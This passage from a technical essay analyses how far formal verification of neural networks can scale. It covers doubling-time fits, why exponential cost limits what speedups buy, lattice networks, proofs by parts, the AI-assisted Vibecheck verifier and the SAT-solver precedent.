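| 107,496 ReLUs, early 2019 | 13.6 million (VGG-16), 2026 | 13 months | 2036 |

The fast growth in the first row comes largely from certified training, which made a much larger network easy to verify. Researchers can't repeat that step, because their largest networks already use it. The third row has the same end point as the second but includes the four years when no larger network was added to this series. The last row adds VGG-16, for which the property covering every pixel probably had a much smaller radius. If a tool had already proven that property in 2022, the doubling time up to then would be about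 six months.

These dates range from 2022 to about 2100 entirely because of the choice of end points. None of the fits allows for the curved functions and products in language models, so even the later dates may be too early.

Holding the problem fixed and measuring the share of images proven robust avoids some of these difficulties. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, that share rose from 46% in 2018 to 66% in 2026, or 2.5 percentage points a year. A straight line through these figures would reach 100% around 2040, which is impossible for a classifier that makes any mistakes, so the share must level off. It also doesn't show whether larger networks can be verified.

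The record also depends on how strict the verification is. Most verifiers check a mathematical model of the network, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) deals with verifying the code that runs it, including every rounding step. Its benchmark has 912 problems written in plain C, and the largest networks have 170,000 parameters, about 800 times fewer than VGG-16. A growth curve for this stricter verification would start much lower and might have a different slope.

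### How much size a speedup buys

Suppose a verifier's work grows as 2^(ck), where k is the number of unstable neurons and c measures how quickly the work grows. Each extra unstable neuron doubles the work if c is 1, but it takes ten to double it if c is 0.1.

Now make the verifier S times faster. In the same time it can handle Δ more unstable neurons, where

2^(c(k + Δ)) = S · 2^(ck), so Δ = log₂(S)/c.

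The result doesn't depend on k. A speedup adds a fixed number of neurons, however many the verifier could already handle.

| Speedup | Neurons added at c = 1 | At c = 0.1 | At c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

For an image classifier, these numbers can be small compared with the whole network. In the residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, about 1.8% were possibly unstable. At that share, a thousandfold speedup, which allows 100 more unstable neurons, would allow about 5,600 more ReLUs, making the network only 5% larger. If computers doubled in speed every two years and c stayed at 0.1, the limit would grow only linearly, by five unstable neurons a year.

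Networks with few inputs follow a different rule. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that for networks with one hidden layer, and for two-level lattice networks, the work grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs stays fixed. The reason is the same limit on on/off patterns that applies to the first layer of an ACAS Xu network. With two inputs, N neurons cut the input space into at most

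1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

pieces. That is 5,051 pieces for 100 neurons and 500,501 for 1,000. The network is linear on each piece, so the verifier needs one small linear program for each piece and output condition.

For a network with d inputs and N neurons, where N is much larger than d, the number of pieces grows roughly as N^d. Ignoring the extra time each piece takes, a speedup of S therefore multiplies the number of neurons that can be verified by about S^(1/d). A thousandfold speedup allows about 32 times as many neurons with two inputs and four times as many with five. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, it allows only 0.2% more, so this kind of proof is impractical for images. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is why the result is consistent with the NP-completeness of the general problem.

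Giving up exact answers doesn't avoid the worst case either. Li and colleagues cite a proof that no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network, unless NP-complete problems can also be solved in polynomial time. A fast incomplete verifier can give good bounds on many networks, but its bounds will be arbitrarily poor on some.

### Why solving times stay far below the worst case

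In published solving times, c is usually much smaller than 1, but no single value fits all of them. For Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST classifiers of the same design, solving took 3.5 seconds per image with 121 possibly unstable neurons and 136 seconds with 546. The time therefore doubled for every 80 additional possibly unstable neurons, which gives a c of about 0.012.

The same rate would give 192 days per image for their CIFAR-10 residual network, which has 1,906 possibly unstable neurons, but the actual average was 15 seconds. For the MNIST network, which has 298 such neurons, the rate would give 16 seconds, but the verifier took 312 seconds.

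A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 1 without relaxation error, and each of 1,000 unstable neurons lowers the bound by at most e. Splitting a neuron removes only that neuron's error.

1. If e is 0.0005, the total error is 0.5. The bound stays positive and the verifier needs no splits.
2. If e is 0.002, the total error is 2. The verifier has to split more than 500 neurons before the remaining error is below 1.
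3. If e is 0.01, the total error is 10, and it has to split more than 900.

The number of unstable neurons is 1,000 each time, but the number of cases ranges from one to more than 2^900, depending on how many splits the verifier needs to close the gap between its bound and zero. Certified training makes e small, which is probably why Gurobi needed no branching for at least half of the images on the residual network. Real verifiers also need fewer splits than in the model, because one split often fixes other neurons or tightens their bounds.

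Solving times vary widely even for networks of the same size. ACAS Xu property 1 covers 45 networks with the same layout, and all of them satisfy it. In 2026, nnenum took between 0.99 and 77.5 seconds per network to prove this, a 78-fold range. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the same proofs, so most of the variation in nnenum's times came from its method rather than from difficulty that every tool would face.

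*Fast BATLLNN* (2021) timed a specialised verifier for two-level lattice networks on 20 randomly generated problems at each size, from 16 to 512 linear functions, using a machine with 32 cores. Timeouts became more common as the networks grew, but the time for the quickest problem at each size rose much more slowly. A record based on the largest network with at least one proof depends on the quickest problems, so it can keep growing even when the typical problem of that size times out.

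### Design, proofs by parts and hardware

Changing the networks could raise the limit faster than improving the verifier. Certified training has already done this once, though it made the networks somewhat less accurate. Designers could go further and choose an architecture that has a fast verification algorithm, such as a lattice network with few inputs.

However, such a network may need many more neurons to compute the same function. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives the example of deep networks whose number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A lattice network must store each distinct linear function separately, so an equivalent lattice network would be exponentially larger. It would be fast to verify for its size, but its size would cancel that advantage. Verifying a larger network is therefore progress only if the network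 can also do more.

Verifying a network's parts separately would reduce the work much more. For a network with 100 unstable neurons, a verifier may have to check up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. If the network can be divided into ten parts that each have ten unstable neurons and can be verified alone, the total is at most 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 cases. With parts of this size, the work would grow in proportion to the number of parts.

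It is hard to decide what to assume where two parts meet. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.3, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.2. Treating the hidden layer and the output as separate parts gives the same loose bound if only each neuron's range passes between them, even if the hidden layer is analyzed exactly. This is because the ranges don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. A more detailed description of the boundary would include this dependence, but it takes more work to compute and check. Ladner and Althoff met the same problem between the layers of GPT-2.

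More hardware is the most predictable of these changes, and it mainly increases the number of proofs. König and colleagues used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time to compare verifiers on 79 networks. With 100 times as much hardware, they could have tested about 100 times as many properties. Using it all to speed up each proof would have let them handle only about 66 more unstable neurons at c = 0.1.

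Extra machines can also run complementary verifiers in parallel. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other missed. But running verifiers together can't decide an instance that is too hard for all of them.

### Vibecheck, a verifier written with AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The tool finished second in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that it decided 3,108 instances in the regular track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

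Vibecheck combines bound propagation, two ways of representing sets of values (zonotopes and star sets), MILP and the adjustable slopes that Xu and colleagues introduced. Wehbe and Bak describe its branch-and-bound solver for GPUs as "maybe new". The other methods were already known, and many took other researchers years to develop.

The two leading tools decided the same number of instances in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN was ahead in ten and Vibecheck in one, TinyImageNet, by a single counterexample. These benchmarks account for most of the difference:

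| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers with sign functions | 36 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 123 | 111 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 184 |
| SoundnessBench | 59 | 53 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 38 | 33 |

Vibecheck's results are strong evidence that AI can greatly shorten the time needed to build a competitive verifier, but much weaker evidence that it can extend the limit of what verifiers can prove. Vibecheck proved slightly fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on both VGG-16 and the CIFAR-100 networks. To extend the limit, a tool would have to prove properties that no other tool can, preferably on larger networks or at larger radii.

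The conditions were also favourable. Bak is one of the two general chairs of VNN-COMP and had already built nnenum, so he knew which methods to ask for and how to spot wrong results. α,β-CROWN's code and the competition's benchmarks are public, and most of the benchmarks date from earlier years. A developer with a coding assistant can test each change on thousands of instances, many with known answers. A developer looking for a new proof method would have no such answers to copy, but would still have a clear measure of success.

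AI could still speed up that search, because researchers who can build a working verifier in two months can try more ideas. But the gains would have to come from tighter bounds or new kinds of proof. If an AI only rewrote existing methods to run 1,000 times faster, verifiers could handle about 100 more unstable neurons at c = 0.1.

### SAT solvers as a precedent

Progress on propositional satisfiability (SAT) is the usual reason for optimism about NP-complete problems. In the early 1990s, SAT solvers handled formulas with hundreds of variables. Today they routinely solve formulas with millions of variables when checking computer chips and software. The improvement came from exploiting the structure of the formulas that engineers need to solve.

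Much of this progress came from clause learning, in which a solver turns each contradiction into a rule against repeating the choices that caused it. Planet applied it to neural networks in 2017. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer later built NeuralSAT on DPLL(T), the framework behind many SMT solvers. NeuralSAT uses bounds on the network to check each set of choices.

Learning from contradictions has not yet had a similar effect on neural network verification. NeuralSAT, which uses this technique, proved fewer CIFAR-100 properties than α,β-CROWN in 2026. BICCOS, which gives α,β-CROWN a form of it, added very few proofs on that benchmark.

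One likely reason is the length of the rules. A rule that forbids one combination of three choices removes an eighth of all the cases, but a rule about 40 choices removes only one in a trillion. A chip is built from small components with few connections, so a contradiction often involves only a few variables, but an image classifier's margin depends on small contributions from many neurons. In the earlier model with 1,000 neurons and an e of 0.01, a proof for one case depends on more than 900 choices, so the rule it produces would hardly ever apply again.

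Each step also takes a verifier longer, because it has to recompute numerical bounds through the layers, while a SAT solver follows the consequences of a choice by looking up short lists of true-or-false conditions. The benchmark that turns logic formulas into networks gives some idea of the difference. Its formulas have 2 to 100 variables, and a modern SAT solver solves formulas of that size in a fraction of a second. With about 100 seconds for each network, PyRAT decided 89 of the 100 networks and nnenum decided 31.

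Size is a poor measure of difficulty for SAT too. A formula encoding the claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, with no two sharing a hole, needs only 420 variables. The claim is obviously false, but the kind of proof that standard solvers produce to refute it grows exponentially with the number of holes. The solvers' success with millions of variables therefore depends on where the formulas come from. Engineers divide a chip into modules so that people can understand and test it, and solvers benefit from that structure. Ordinary training does not give a neural network a comparable structure, although certified training partly does by making many neurons stable.
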